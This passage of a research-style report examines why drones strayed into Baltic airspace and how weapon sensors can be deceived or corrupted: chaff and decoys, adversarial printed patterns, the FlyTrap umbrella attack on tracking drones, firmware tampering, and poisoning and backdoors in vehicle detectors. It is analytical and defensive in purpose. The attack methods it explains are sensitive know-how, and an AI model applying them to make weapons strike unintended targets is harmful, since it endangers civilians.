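Gdynia researchers also worked with GPSPATRON, a company that sells monitoring equipment. Inside GNSS, a trade magazine, summarises two of their studies. Monitoring on land in 2024 recorded more than 84 hours of interference, most of it jamming, and measurements from a ship the following year showed a shift towards spoofing. In the first study, the interference recorded on the ground did not coincide with the interference aircraft experienced, which is a further reason not to assume that a disturbance to airliners also affected a drone flying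 at treetop height. The researchers also found strong signs that some of the transmitters were mobile, so any count of antennas would quickly go out of date.

### Did Russia steer the drones into the Baltic states?

Ukraine and Lithuania make slightly different accusations. Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, said of the Rēzekne strike that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". This accuses Russia only of pushing drones away, which any country under attack tries to do to protect its ports. Kęstutis Budrys, Lithuania's foreign minister, went further and said that Russia was deliberately redirecting drones into Baltic airspace. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia reroutes drones towards the Baltic states, but Sybiha did not say that Russia chooses where the drones go.

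Russia denies steering the drones. It says the Baltic states let Ukraine attack through their airspace, and its state media published a picture of an alleged flight path to support this. Estonia's interior minister called the picture false. In May, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without giving evidence, that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Baltic territory, and warned that NATO membership would not protect Latvia from "just retribution".

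Ukraine, Lithuania and Russia each have reasons to prefer their own account. Ukraine depends on Baltic support and would rather blame Russian transmitters than its own route planning. Lithuania wants stronger NATO air defences and has a better case for them if Russia sent the drones deliberately. Russia gains if Baltic voters turn against Ukraine, and admitting that it had aimed armed drones at NATO members would be dangerous. These interests don't make any of the statements false, but they are a reason to look for other evidence.

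There is decent evidence of interference. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes "heavy electronic warfare, including GPS spoofing and jamming" during the incident on 19 May. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports that, after another night of incursions, Colonel Uku Arold of the Estonian military said some of the drones had flown in straight lines and others had not, which suggested that Russian countermeasures had affected them. A crooked path is limited evidence of interference, because planners also program turns to avoid air defences. The Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* describes a drone that flew towards the Estonian city of Narva around the start of September and then turned back into Russia. It may have been spoofed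 or reached a planned turn.

Interference can also send a drone into Estonia without anyone steering it there. Suppose that jamming cuts off a drone's satellite signal and its compass heading is wrong by 5 degrees. Its sideways error is then

distance flown × tan(5°)

which comes to about 44 kilometres after 500 kilometres of flight. That is enough to turn an attack on Ust-Luga into a crash near Auvere. A better inertial system would drift less, but the drone would still be going wherever its own errors took it.

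Spoofing can have the same accidental result. A defender who broadcasts one fixed false position to protect a port may not know where each drone will go. To send a drone into Estonia on purpose, the defender would need to know roughly where it was and where it was heading, and choose the false position to match. That is easier than the fine control that Humphreys' team found difficult, because a country is a large target. Russia could probably do it, at least with drones it was tracking.

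If Russia were routinely diverting drones into the Baltic states on purpose, more should have arrived, because one spoofer should divert many of the drones in a wave together. Estonia counted about three on each day with an incursion, which looks more like a side effect of defending a port. This is not decisive, since Russia shoots down many of the drones and might want only a few to cross so that it could deny responsibility.

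Malfunction and human error are plausible alternatives to both explanations. Herem mentions mistakes in a drone's settings, technical faults and Russian air defences, which he says can affect a drone electronically or physically. A drone damaged by shrapnel might fly some distance in the wrong direction. Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* quotes him as saying that "it is not possible to identify a proven cause" for each drone's deviation. He adds that nobody can give a well-founded explanation of why one drone flew across Lithuania and Latvia into Estonia on 11 November. His caution makes him more credible than the foreign ministers, although Estonia supports Ukraine too.

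Herem rejects the Russian claim that Ukraine uses Estonian airspace on purpose. He argues that thousands of drones attacked targets near Estonia, but only 39 crossed the border, most of them briefly. This is a reasonable argument that Ukraine doesn't regularly send drones through Estonia, but it can't rule out an occasional deliberate shortcut, particularly since Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

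Criminal investigators have not settled the matter either. In October Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case because the explosion had destroyed too much of the drone. ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* reports that they consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned a forensic examination but could not establish where the drone came from. Herem lists the drone as Ukrainian, which is very probably right given the attack on Ust-Luga that night. A month before the Auvere case closed, a Finnish prosecutor ended the investigations into the drones that fell in Finland, as Kaleva's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026) reports.

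A drone's flight log, if it survived the crash, could largely explain why the drone went off course. A gap in the satellite data would point to jamming, and a computed track that reached Ust-Luga while the drone was in Estonia would point to spoofing. Wrong coordinates would point to a mistake by the people who programmed the drone. The log would not show what a Russian operator intended, though repeated diversions that matched each drone's route would raise suspicion.

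Wreckage can also be misleading, because Ukrainian parts in a crater don't prove that Ukraine launched the drone. In August, Lithuania's defence minister warned that Russia might use parts of recovered Ukrainian drones to stage an attack on Baltic infrastructure, according to Euronews' *Russia might use fake Ukrainian drones to target Baltic infrastructure, Lithuania warns* (2026). There is no sign that this has happened.

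Russian interference probably caused a good share of the incursions. Deliberate steering towards the Baltic states is possible but unproven. RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia's propaganda* (2026) quotes an adviser at Estonia's defence ministry who said in April that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted". Eight months later, the available evidence still did not establish much more than that.

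### How many drones go astray

The best figures on drones that disappear in flight concern Russian attacks on Ukraine. In Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025), researchers at this Washington institute compiled Ukrainian military reports for 1 March to 12 May 2025. The Shahed 136 is a propeller-driven strike drone of Iranian design. Russia launched 7,974 drones over those 73 days, including decoys:

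| Outcome | Drones | Share of launches |
|---|---|---|
| Shot down | 4,188 | 52.5% |
| "Lost" | 2,785 | 34.9% |
| Hit their targets | 999 | 12.5% |
| Fate unknown | 2 | under 0.1% |

Electronic warfare may not account for all of the roughly 1,150 drones "lost" each month. A drone can also disappear because its engine fails, and a decoy may fly until it runs out of fuel. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine intercepts 44 of 91 Russian drones in overnight assault* reports that the Ukrainian air force attributed ten losses to technical failures after one October night on which Russia launched 91 drones. The monthly figure is therefore an upper limit for electronic warfare, unless some of the drones counted as shot down had already lost their way. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites an older estimate from another think tank, the Institute for the Study of War,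 that attributes all "lost" drones to electronic warfare.

Excluding decoys further lowers the estimated number of armed drones lost. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) estimates that strike drones made up about 60 per cent of launches in late 2025. If the same share applied to the drones lost that spring, about 690 of those lost each month were armed.

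Anokhin's later figures can't be used to extend the series because they count lost drones as interceptions. Russia launched 54,538 drones in 2025, so monthly losses may have grown. But Anokhin also reports that Russia has fitted 16-element antennas that resist Ukrainian jamming, which would reduce the share of drones lost, so the monthly total is very uncertain.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the lost drones hit something Russia did not intend to hit. Such a count would be very hard to make in Ukraine, because when a Russian drone destroys a house in a Ukrainian town, an observer can't easily tell whether someone chose that house, the drone missed a nearby substation, or Ukrainian jamming pushed it there.

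The Baltic incidents are easier to count because neither side admits to aiming at anything there. If Herem's "thousands" means at least 2,000 drones, fewer than 2 per cent entered Estonia and at most 0.3 per cent came down there. The counts behind these rates are minimums, because some drones cross unseen and a wreck in a forest may go unnoticed. In August people found drone debris near Aakre in Estonia, and the authorities could not work out when it had arrived. The clearest strikes on structures in Estonia and Latvia were on the chimney at Auvere and the depot at Rēzekne.

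The risk from one flight is thus small, but a military that launches thousands of drones past a border should expect several to come down on the other side every year. Höller attributes the lack of deaths up to May largely to luck. NATO's restrained response also helped limit the consequences.

### If the drones had chosen their own targets

The incidents show that armed drones in a real war regularly leave their planned course under interference that neither their users nor the countries they fly over can reconstruct afterwards. An autonomous weapon with the same navigation equipment would be exposed to the same interference. Ukraine has responded by adding directional antennas, cameras and inertial backups to its newer long-range drones, and an autonomous weapon could carry them too.

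A pre-programmed drone that goes astray comes down where its navigation error leads it or where its fuel runs out, which over the eastern Baltic usually means forest, farmland or water. An autonomous weapon that went astray would search the wrong area for a target. It might recognise nothing and hit nothing, and so be safer than the drones of 2026. Or it might find and accurately attack things that resembled its target, far more often than a falling drone hits a building by chance. We can't tell from the Baltic figures which effect would be larger.

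The strike on Rēzekne may be an example of the second possibility. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil terminals, and the drone hit oil tanks. This may be a coincidence, especially since a damaged depot is more likely to be noticed than a drone that crashes in a bog. But some Ukrainian long-range drones use a camera to correct their final approach, and such a drone might mistake Latvian tanks for the Russian ones in its stored images. No published evidence shows that the drones at Rēzekne had such a system or that it made this mistake. However, an autonomous weapon ordered to find and attack fuel tanks would have correctly identified the depot as a match. Only its position could have revealed the error, and its navigation system would already have got that wrong.

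## Deceiving the sensors that recognise targets

An adversary can deceive a weapon's seeker as well as its navigation, so the weapon can attack the wrong thing even when its position data is accurate. The adversary can hide a real target, such as a vehicle, so that the software doesn't detect it. The adversary can also present a false target, such as a dummy launcher, or move the weapon's lock by making the tracking software drop one object and follow another.

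Hiding a target doesn't by itself cause an unintended strike, because it leaves the weapon with nothing to attack. For an unintended strike to happen, the software has to accept the wrong object as a target. An attacker can cause this by making the software detect a target where there is none, or by shifting its lock to another object. The result may be harmless if the object is a plywood dummy in an empty field. It is much worse if the dummy stands beside a farmhouse, or if the software has mistaken a real bus for a launcher. Hiding a target can also lead to an unintended strike indirectly, since a weapon that loses its target may keep searching and lock on to something else.

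### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, so anyone who can change how the scene looks can change the image. Smoke, darkness or a camouflage net can mask a vehicle, and a full-size dummy or a printed design supplies a false signal. The recognition software scores a masked vehicle below the detection threshold and draws no box around it, but it marks a good dummy launcher with the same box and score as a real one.

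An infrared seeker measures heat radiation. Older ones steer towards the strongest source in view, normally an engine or its exhaust. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface at 2,000 kelvin gives off 16 times as much as the same area at 1,000 kelvin, and a small flare can outshine a large engine. The seeker then follows the flare as it falls away from the aircraft. Newer seekers form a heat image and compare shapes, which makes a simple flare less effective. But insulation or smoke that blocks infrared can still hide a warm vehicle, and a heater inside a dummy can give it roughly the heat outline of a real vehicle, so that the software classifies it as one with its engine running.

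A radar seeker sends out radio pulses and measures their echoes. If an echo returns after a time t, then

distance = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, and the 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back. The strength of the echo depends on the target's size, shape and angle, and a ship usually returns a much stronger one from the side than from the bow. Noise can drown the echo. Chaff, a cloud of thin metallised strips, produces a large echo of its own, and so does a metal corner a metre or so across, because it reflects the pulse straight back to the radar. An electronic decoy can record the pulse and send it back late, which creates a target further away than anything real. The software often has only the strength, extent and speed of an echo to go on, so it reports a ship-sized contact. A seeker that only listens for hostile radars, like the Harpy's, is open to a decoy transmitter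 that imitates one.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a cloud of points that traces the shapes of objects. An attacker can fire laser light into the sensor at the right moments to make it record points where there is nothing, and the software may group these points into a vehicle or an obstacle. Dust and surfaces that absorb or deflect the laser leave gaps in the cloud where there are real objects. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper on drones that follow people, lists several earlier studies of attacks on lidar, mainly on self-driving cars. Lidar is much less common on cheap strike drones because of its weight and cost.

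Sensor fusion can expose some of these deceptions, since a plywood launcher gives off no engine heat and a chaff cloud doesn't look like a ship on camera.

### The Exocets that hit the Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group. The missiles set fire to the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores, and twelve men died. According to a common account, British chaff had drawn the missiles away from a warship.

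*Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022) reconstructs the attack from ships' logs, declassified reports and correspondence with witnesses. Brooks served as an officer on the ship. In his account, the pilots picked the largest of three ships on their radar and released the missiles within 30 miles of it. The missiles flew most of the way on inertial guidance at about 10 miles a minute. Their radar seekers switched on in the last 5 miles or so, which left about half a minute to find a ship, lock on and, if the lock failed, search again.

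The British used chaff in two ways. Ships fire distraction chaff before a missile's seeker has locked on, to create other large echoes that it may lock on to instead. They fire seduction chaff close to themselves when the seeker may already be following them. The wind then carries the cloud away from the ship, and the seeker's lock may move with it. The frigate Ambuscade fired distraction chaff, and the carrier Hermes fired seduction chaff while turning her bow to the missiles to reduce her echo. The Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff launchers because there had been no time to fit any.

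Brooks thinks the missiles probably locked on to chaff briefly, flew through it, lost the lock and searched again. Hermes was ahead of them, bow-on and trailing chaff, as was the Atlantic Conveyor, side-on and unprotected. A lookout on Hermes said a missile was coming towards the carrier when it suddenly turned right and hit the Atlantic Conveyor.

The sources agree that British ships fired chaff and that at least one missile then hit the Atlantic Conveyor, but they don't establish that the missiles had been following a warship beforehand. In Hansard (1983), an MP asked how missiles aimed at Hermes had been deflected, and a defence minister replied that the missiles were fired at the carrier group, failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area. His answer is consistent with the missiles' lock having moved from a warship to the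 Atlantic Conveyor, but also with the seekers never having locked on to a warship. Operators on Hermes concluded from a change in the missiles' signal that the missiles had locked on to the carrier, though such a reading, made under attack, could be wrong. A website about Ambuscade, in *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, says only that her chaff "may have diverted" the missile.

The evidence for other parts of the story is even weaker, including which ship the pilots fired at. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, believed it was Ambuscade. Brooks argues that it was Hermes because she was the largest ship in view, and other historians have suggested the carrier Invincible or a landing ship. The number of missiles that hit is also uncertain. The naval history page *F47 HMS Coventry MV Atlantic Conveyor sunk* reports one hit and says little is known about what happened to the second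 missile.

Brooks also found that Hermes had ordered the Atlantic Conveyor on to a course of 040°, which exposed her side to the missiles, although the plan was to turn her stern to them. He suggests that someone garbled an order to turn 40 degrees to port. That turn would have taken her from 170° to 130°, directly away from missiles coming from 310°, but he cites no document that records such a mistake. The Board of Inquiry's main file is open to readers at Kew, according to The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*. Another National Archives entry, *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict*, lists some of the witness statements as closed.

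Chaff very probably contributed to the loss of the Atlantic Conveyor. It is plausible that the chaff also drew the missiles away from Hermes, but that claim rests on witness accounts and geometry. The Exocet was not an autonomous weapon, because human pilots had chosen a target. But its seeker selected a new target when it searched again, and the people firing the chaff had no control over what it would find. The Atlantic Conveyor was part of the British force, but a ferry of the same size at the edge of the search area could have returned an equally strong echo.

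### Patterns that mislead vision models

Unlike traditional decoys for cameras, adversarial patterns don't have to look like the real thing. A vision model learns from examples which combinations of colour, edge and texture go with each class of object, and some patterns strongly shift its output even though a person sees only coloured blotches.

An attacker finds one by search. A computer adds a trial pattern to many images, runs the model on them, and works out which small changes to the pattern would push the model's output the desired way. It makes those changes and repeats the process thousands of times. To hide a vehicle, the attacker looks for the pattern p that makes

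average over t of score(image with p, seen under conditions t)

as small as possible. The score is the model's confidence that the vehicle is there, and t covers distance, viewing angle, light and the imperfections of printing. To invent a target, the attacker makes the score for the desired class as large as possible instead. The average matters because a pattern tuned to a single image usually stops working when the camera moves. The attacker also has to rule out colours that a printer cannot reproduce and detail too fine for a distant camera to resolve.

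This method was first used on digital images and objects close to the camera. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes how earlier groups printed patterns that hid people from a detector at ground level, deceived face recognition with spectacle frames, and changed how models read road signs.

A general-purpose pattern is much less effective than one designed for a specific image. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 aerial images of vehicles, and all 24 succeeded against the model they were designed for. A single pattern meant to work on any vehicle, at any height, succeeded on about 42 per cent of the same images. Only the general-purpose pattern resembles a real attack, because an attacker cannot reprint a decal for every frame of a drone's video.

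An attack is easiest when the attacker has white-box access, meaning a copy of the model that lets them calculate exactly how each change to the pattern affects its output. Without a copy, the attacker designs the pattern on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the real one. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial car detectors, tests both an attacker who doesn't know the defence and one who has the defended model's parameters. Even the better-informed attacker can change only a small part of the scene, which makes a printed attack weaker than one that alters the image file.

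### Printed patterns on cars, seen from above

Fooling a system that recognises vehicles from the air is harder than fooling a car that reads a road sign from a few metres away. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' examples, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal would be only about 36 pixels across. Doubling the camera's height would cut the decal's total number of pixels to a quarter.

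Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns on three real cars. They had full access to the detector, an older model, YOLOv3, and tried only to hide the cars. One pattern was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and the other was a set of 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car.

In digital tests, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent and the roof sheet by 73 per cent. Random patterns in the same positions cut it by 21 and 29 per cent. The roof sheet did better outdoors. Seen from about 40 metres up, it reduced confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of the normal level, whereas the strips left it at 43 per cent in one test and 75 per cent in the other. The roof sheet moves with the car, but Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative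 to it, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make them less effective.

Results for the roof sheet were more mixed when it was viewed from a drone at 60 metres, with the detector's confidence at 21, 51 and 75 per cent of normal. The two weakest effects came in direct sunlight. Training the patterns on simulated snow, rain and fog also made them weaker in most of the digital tests. These results show an effect on one known detector, but the outdoor tests compared the patterned cars with bare ones, so part of the effect may come from covering the roof with any large sheet of paper.

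Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of the design itself by comparing their pattern with an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulated flights over vehicles, they tested four detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, as well as segmentation models, which label every pixel. The pattern made the detectors miss a vehicle in 3 to 7 per cent of cases, compared with 1 to 5 per cent for the ordinary decal. The design added at most 2.6 percentage points. Some segmentation models were much more vulnerable.

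Height and angle made a large difference. Against one segmentation model that the pattern was designed to fool, the success rate from nearly overhead fell from 69 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. A drone diving at 20 metres a second descends from 60 metres to 20 in two seconds. A pattern that works only at close range would therefore take effect after the drone had chosen its target and begun its attack. It might still cause a miss, but there would be little time for any other effect.

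The same team printed its decal and photographed it on die-cast model vehicles, at distances that matched the simulated heights. None of the 21 usable tests succeeded. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of 21 failures in a row. The simulation had predicted a lower rate, 12.1 per cent, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a weak effect from none. The only success came outside these 21 tests, at a shorter distance than the simulation covered.

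The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Woo and Lee measured a drop in the detector's confidence, while Shrestha and colleagues counted vehicles that went undetected and subtracted the effect of an ordinary decal. Earlier physical tests also disagree. Shrestha and colleagues cite one group that reported success against an overhead detector with patterns on and around cars, and another that concluded the real-world threat may be lower than previous work implied. The evidence suggests that an attacker who knows the model can sometimes hide a vehicle from a detector at low altitude. None of these outdoor tests tried to make a detector misclassify one kind of vehicle as another, so they don't show whether that is possible.

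### FlyTrap: drawing a drone towards an umbrella

FlyTrap is an attack on tracking, the stage after detection. A team at the University of California, Irvine, presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. It targets drones that follow a chosen person at a steady distance, as many camera drones do.

Such a drone judges distance from the size of the box its software draws around the person. If the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone flies forward until the box returns to its original size. In FlyTrap, the person being followed opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracking software locks on to a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The box shrinks as if the person were walking away, so the drone flies closer.

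Under a simple camera model, the drone stops when

d = λ × r × d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and r is the size of the false box relative to the umbrella. If the umbrella looks as large as the person and the box covers a quarter of its width, a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 3. To bring it closer still, the box has to keep shrinking relative to the umbrella as the umbrella fills more of the image. Xie and colleagues therefore designed some patterns with smaller features nested inside larger ones, so that the software locks on to a new, smaller area as the drone approaches.

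The widely quoted success rate of 100 per cent comes from white-box tests of a drone the team built. For safety, someone carried the drone instead of flying it, starting at seven distances between 6 and 12 metres from the umbrella and moving towards it until the box returned to its original size. Both nested patterns brought the drone to within half a metre every time, and patterns without nesting never did. The paper also reports 100 per cent for getting within 9 metres, the assumed range of a net gun, but that figure means little because some tests began closer than that.

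The tests on commercial drones are more informative, because the team had no access to their software and the drones flew themselves. Each drone made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crashed in 60% of flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crashed in 80% of flights |

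With only ten flights, a 60 per cent result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The two drones that crashed also had less than two metres to cover. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks its tracking result and that these light models do not. In a separate demonstration, the team captured a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after the umbrella drew it in.

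Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it didn't have the nested design. Its pattern looks somewhat like a small standing person. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so hiding the person was not enough to cause the effect. The team doesn't report testing an ordinary printed photograph of a person on these drones. In digital tests on models it had access to, such photographs scored 36 per cent on average, against 54 per cent for the nested patterns. Some of the effect on the commercial drones may therefore come from showing the software a small picture of a person, much like an old-fashioned decoy.

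The attack worked reliably up to about 20 metres, and some patterns were still effective at 30 or 40. In simulation it tolerated an aiming error of about 10 degrees but was much weaker at 30 degrees. The attacker has to be the person the drone is following and notice it in time to open the umbrella. UC Irvine (2026) says that the team reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir, and that the attack could have criminal uses, such as evading police drones, and protective ones, such as stopping a stalker's drone.

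FlyTrap shows that a printed object, in this case an umbrella, can control a drone's movement as well as what its software reports. A false bounding box could also corrupt the distance estimate of a drone like Scaleout's. But FlyTrap draws a drone towards the person holding the umbrella, and an attacking drone already flies towards its target. To cause an unintended strike on someone else, an adversary would have to move the drone's lock to a different object and keep it there.

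Xie and colleagues describe earlier laboratory work that used a projector to shift a tracker's bounding box on to or off its target. The method needed suitable light and a flat surface close to the target, which an adversary can seldom arrange on a battlefield in daylight.

### Why false targets are harder to create

An attacker can hide a vehicle by pushing one score below a threshold, which many different disturbances can do. Creating a false target is harder because it has to score high for one particular class and keep roughly the right size and position as the weapon approaches. If the weapon has several sensors, the false target also has to match their readings, and if a drone ranks the targets it detects, the false one has to outscore the real ones in view. The attacker may not know which classes the weapon is programmed to find, or how it ranks them.

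The weapon's rules for accepting a target also affect the difficulty. Suppose a false target gets a high score in 80 per cent of frames, and the frames are independent. If the software requires ten detections in a row, any given run of ten succeeds with a probability of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

Software that accepts targets quickly, so that it misses fewer real ones, is also easier to deceive with false ones. If one detection is enough, a false target succeeds almost at once. Requiring several detections makes less difference than it would if errors were independent, because successive frames are so similar that errors tend to come in runs.

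Physical decoys avoid most of the problems with adversarial patterns. An inflatable launcher looks like a launcher from many distances and angles, and its maker needs no knowledge of the vision model. Flares and chaff can move a lock because the seekers they work against rely on simple features such as heat or echo strength. Decoys are an old and practical way to create false targets or move a lock. There is little outdoor evidence on adversarial patterns, and most of it concerns civilian cars and consumer drones. Militaries have little reason to publish tests of their own seekers, so patterns could work better or worse against them than in the published tests.

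Attackers may know more about military models than the secrecy around them suggests. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that a developer who adapts a public vision model for a weapon usually changes only a small part of it. An adversary can download the original and look for weaknesses that are likely to survive the adaptation, without having to poison the training data. In a war, the adversary may also recover the finished model from a crashed drone. Having a copy of the model seems to matter a great deal, because Xie and colleagues' nested patterns scored only 4 per cent on average against models they were not designed for.

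A pattern that deceives one drone is likely to deceive every other drone that runs the same software and sees the pattern from a similar distance and angle. Using different models across a fleet would limit how many drones one pattern could deceive. Feldman and colleagues recommend this, but note that developers tend to converge on a single best model for a task.

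## Tampering with the software and data behind the sensors

Corrupting a weapon's data leaves its sensors working but makes its software misinterpret their signals. A jammer or decoy has to be close enough to affect the weapon during its mission, while an attacker can corrupt the data months earlier and in another country, and the error spreads to every weapon that receives the altered file. But the attacker needs access, perhaps to a factory, a maintenance computer or a network, which is usually harder to get than a place to put a jammer.

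### Where tampering can happen

Most sensors contain a small computer. Its built-in program, called firmware, turns raw measurements into the numbers the rest of the weapon uses. Altered firmware in a satellite navigation receiver could report the right position until the weapon reached a certain area and then add an error. The directional antennas and encrypted signals that protect against spoofing wouldn't help, because the real signal arrives intact and the receiver falsifies the result. Comparing its output with another sensor's might still reveal the error.

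An attacker could alter firmware at the factory or pass off a counterfeit part as genuine. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that counterfeit parts pose a risk to weapons, but that the Pentagon security tests it reviewed did not cover them. Defence officials also said that programme offices might not know which industrial control systems (computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines) their weapons contained.

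Maintenance crews connect computers to a weapon to install updates and load missions, and malicious code can spread from those computers. Many devices therefore accept only updates with the maker's digital signature, a code that an outsider can't forge. The signature doesn't help if the attacker altered the software before the maker signed it. Leaving old software in place is also risky. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Such care is reasonable because a faulty patch can do far more harm in a missile than in an email system. Some deployed weapons also have to return to a particular site for patches, and they operate with known weaknesses until then.

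A weapon also carries reference data, such as the map that it compares with its camera images. If someone shifted every coordinate in this map by a hundredth of a degree of latitude, or about 1.1 kilometres, the software would still match the images to the right part of the map, but it would reset the weapon's computed position to a point 1.1 kilometres from the true one. The weapon would miss by that distance unless its planners took the target's coordinates from the same altered map, in which case the errors would cancel. A satellite position would conflict with the map, but a jammed weapon has none, and software designed to detect spoofing might reject the satellite position and use the map.

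Attackers can alter target libraries, which describe what a seeker should look for, in the same way. If someone added an airport radar's signal to the library of a radar-homing weapon like the Harpy, the weapon would home in on the airport's radar even though its receiver and matching software were working correctly. A checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, can show that someone has changed the file. It does not help if the attacker can also replace the checksum, or if the data were already wrong when the checksum was computed.

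### Backdoors in recognition models

Developers train a recognition model on thousands of images, each labelled with its contents. Few militaries have enough labelled pictures of hostile vehicles, so developers often start with a public dataset or a model that someone else has trained. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect* that doing without these is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. An attacker can plant errors in such a dataset, which is called data poisoning.

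Crude poisoning makes the model worse at recognising everything, and ordinary tests would reveal that. A backdoor is meant to pass those tests. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a model with a backdoor as one that performs normally on ordinary images and misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears. In a common version, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels. The trained model then behaves like this:

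image without the patch → correct class

image with the patch → class chosen by the attacker

The model could score 95 per cent on ten thousand test images without testers finding the backdoor, because none of the images contains the patch. Testers can't add the patch themselves because they don't know what it looks like. An adversarial pattern, by contrast, exploits errors that a model already makes, so the attacker doesn't have to interfere with its training.

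A trigger can make the model misclassify an object or fail to detect it. An army could put a trigger on its own tanks to keep the weapon from detecting them. To cause an unintended strike, it would have to put a trigger on or near something the weapon's user wants to spare, such as a bus or the user's own trucks. The weapon would also have to come close enough for its sensors to pick up the trigger.

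### A poisoning test with military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested poisoning on 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a coloured patch to some of the training images and labelled the objects in those images as military trucks. They then trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and put the patch on every test image to see how often the detectors wrongly reported a truck. They also measured performance on clean images with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

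The ranges below cover nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across:

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
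| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |

The attack became fairly effective only when it had visibly damaged the detector. The poisoned detectors also mistook other objects for trucks in images without the patch, often at least as frequently as in images with it. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that most of the errors came from the false labels rather than the patch. If so, the test produced badly trained detectors rather than working backdoors. A developer would probably notice the problem by testing on correctly labelled images, or by looking through a dataset in which one in five pictures had the wrong label.

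The experiment's conditions differ from those a fielded weapon would face. Most of the images show vehicles from the ground and large in the frame, whereas a strike drone's camera would show them from above and small. The team added the patches digitally, so the results don't show whether a detector would respond to a printed one. The dataset was also small. An earlier version of the attack did better on two large sets of everyday photographs, succeeding in 48.5 and 75.7 per cent of cases with 30 per cent of the images poisoned.

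The same team built a tool to find poisoned images before training. It uses a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network learned from ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs an unfamiliar patch badly, and the tool flags an image if the reconstruction error in any small area is unusually large. With a 25-pixel patch, the tool would rate a poisoned image from the military set as more suspicious than a clean one about 94 per cent of the time. It did little better than chance with patches of 10 or 15 pixels, which matters because YOLOv10's error rate with 30 per cent of the images poisoned was highest with a 10-pixel patch.

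Other researchers have since worked on more reliable backdoors. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that existing attacks on detectors still failed in some cases even with far more poisoned data. Their own method changes the quantity that training minimises, so the attacker has to control the training as well as the images. A supplier of ready-trained models could therefore use it, but not someone who can only add images to a public dataset.

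Attackers also have difficulty making a backdoor respond to a physical object. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with digital triggers responded less reliably to physical ones. *DETOUR* (2026) tries to overcome this by training a detector to react to an ordinary mug from many viewpoints. A familiar object would attract less attention than a strange coloured patch, though it might also appear in a test by accident and expose the backdoor. The threat to weapons is credible, particularly from a compromised supplier, but these experiments don't show that anyone could reliably use a backdoor to direct a drone at a chosen victim.

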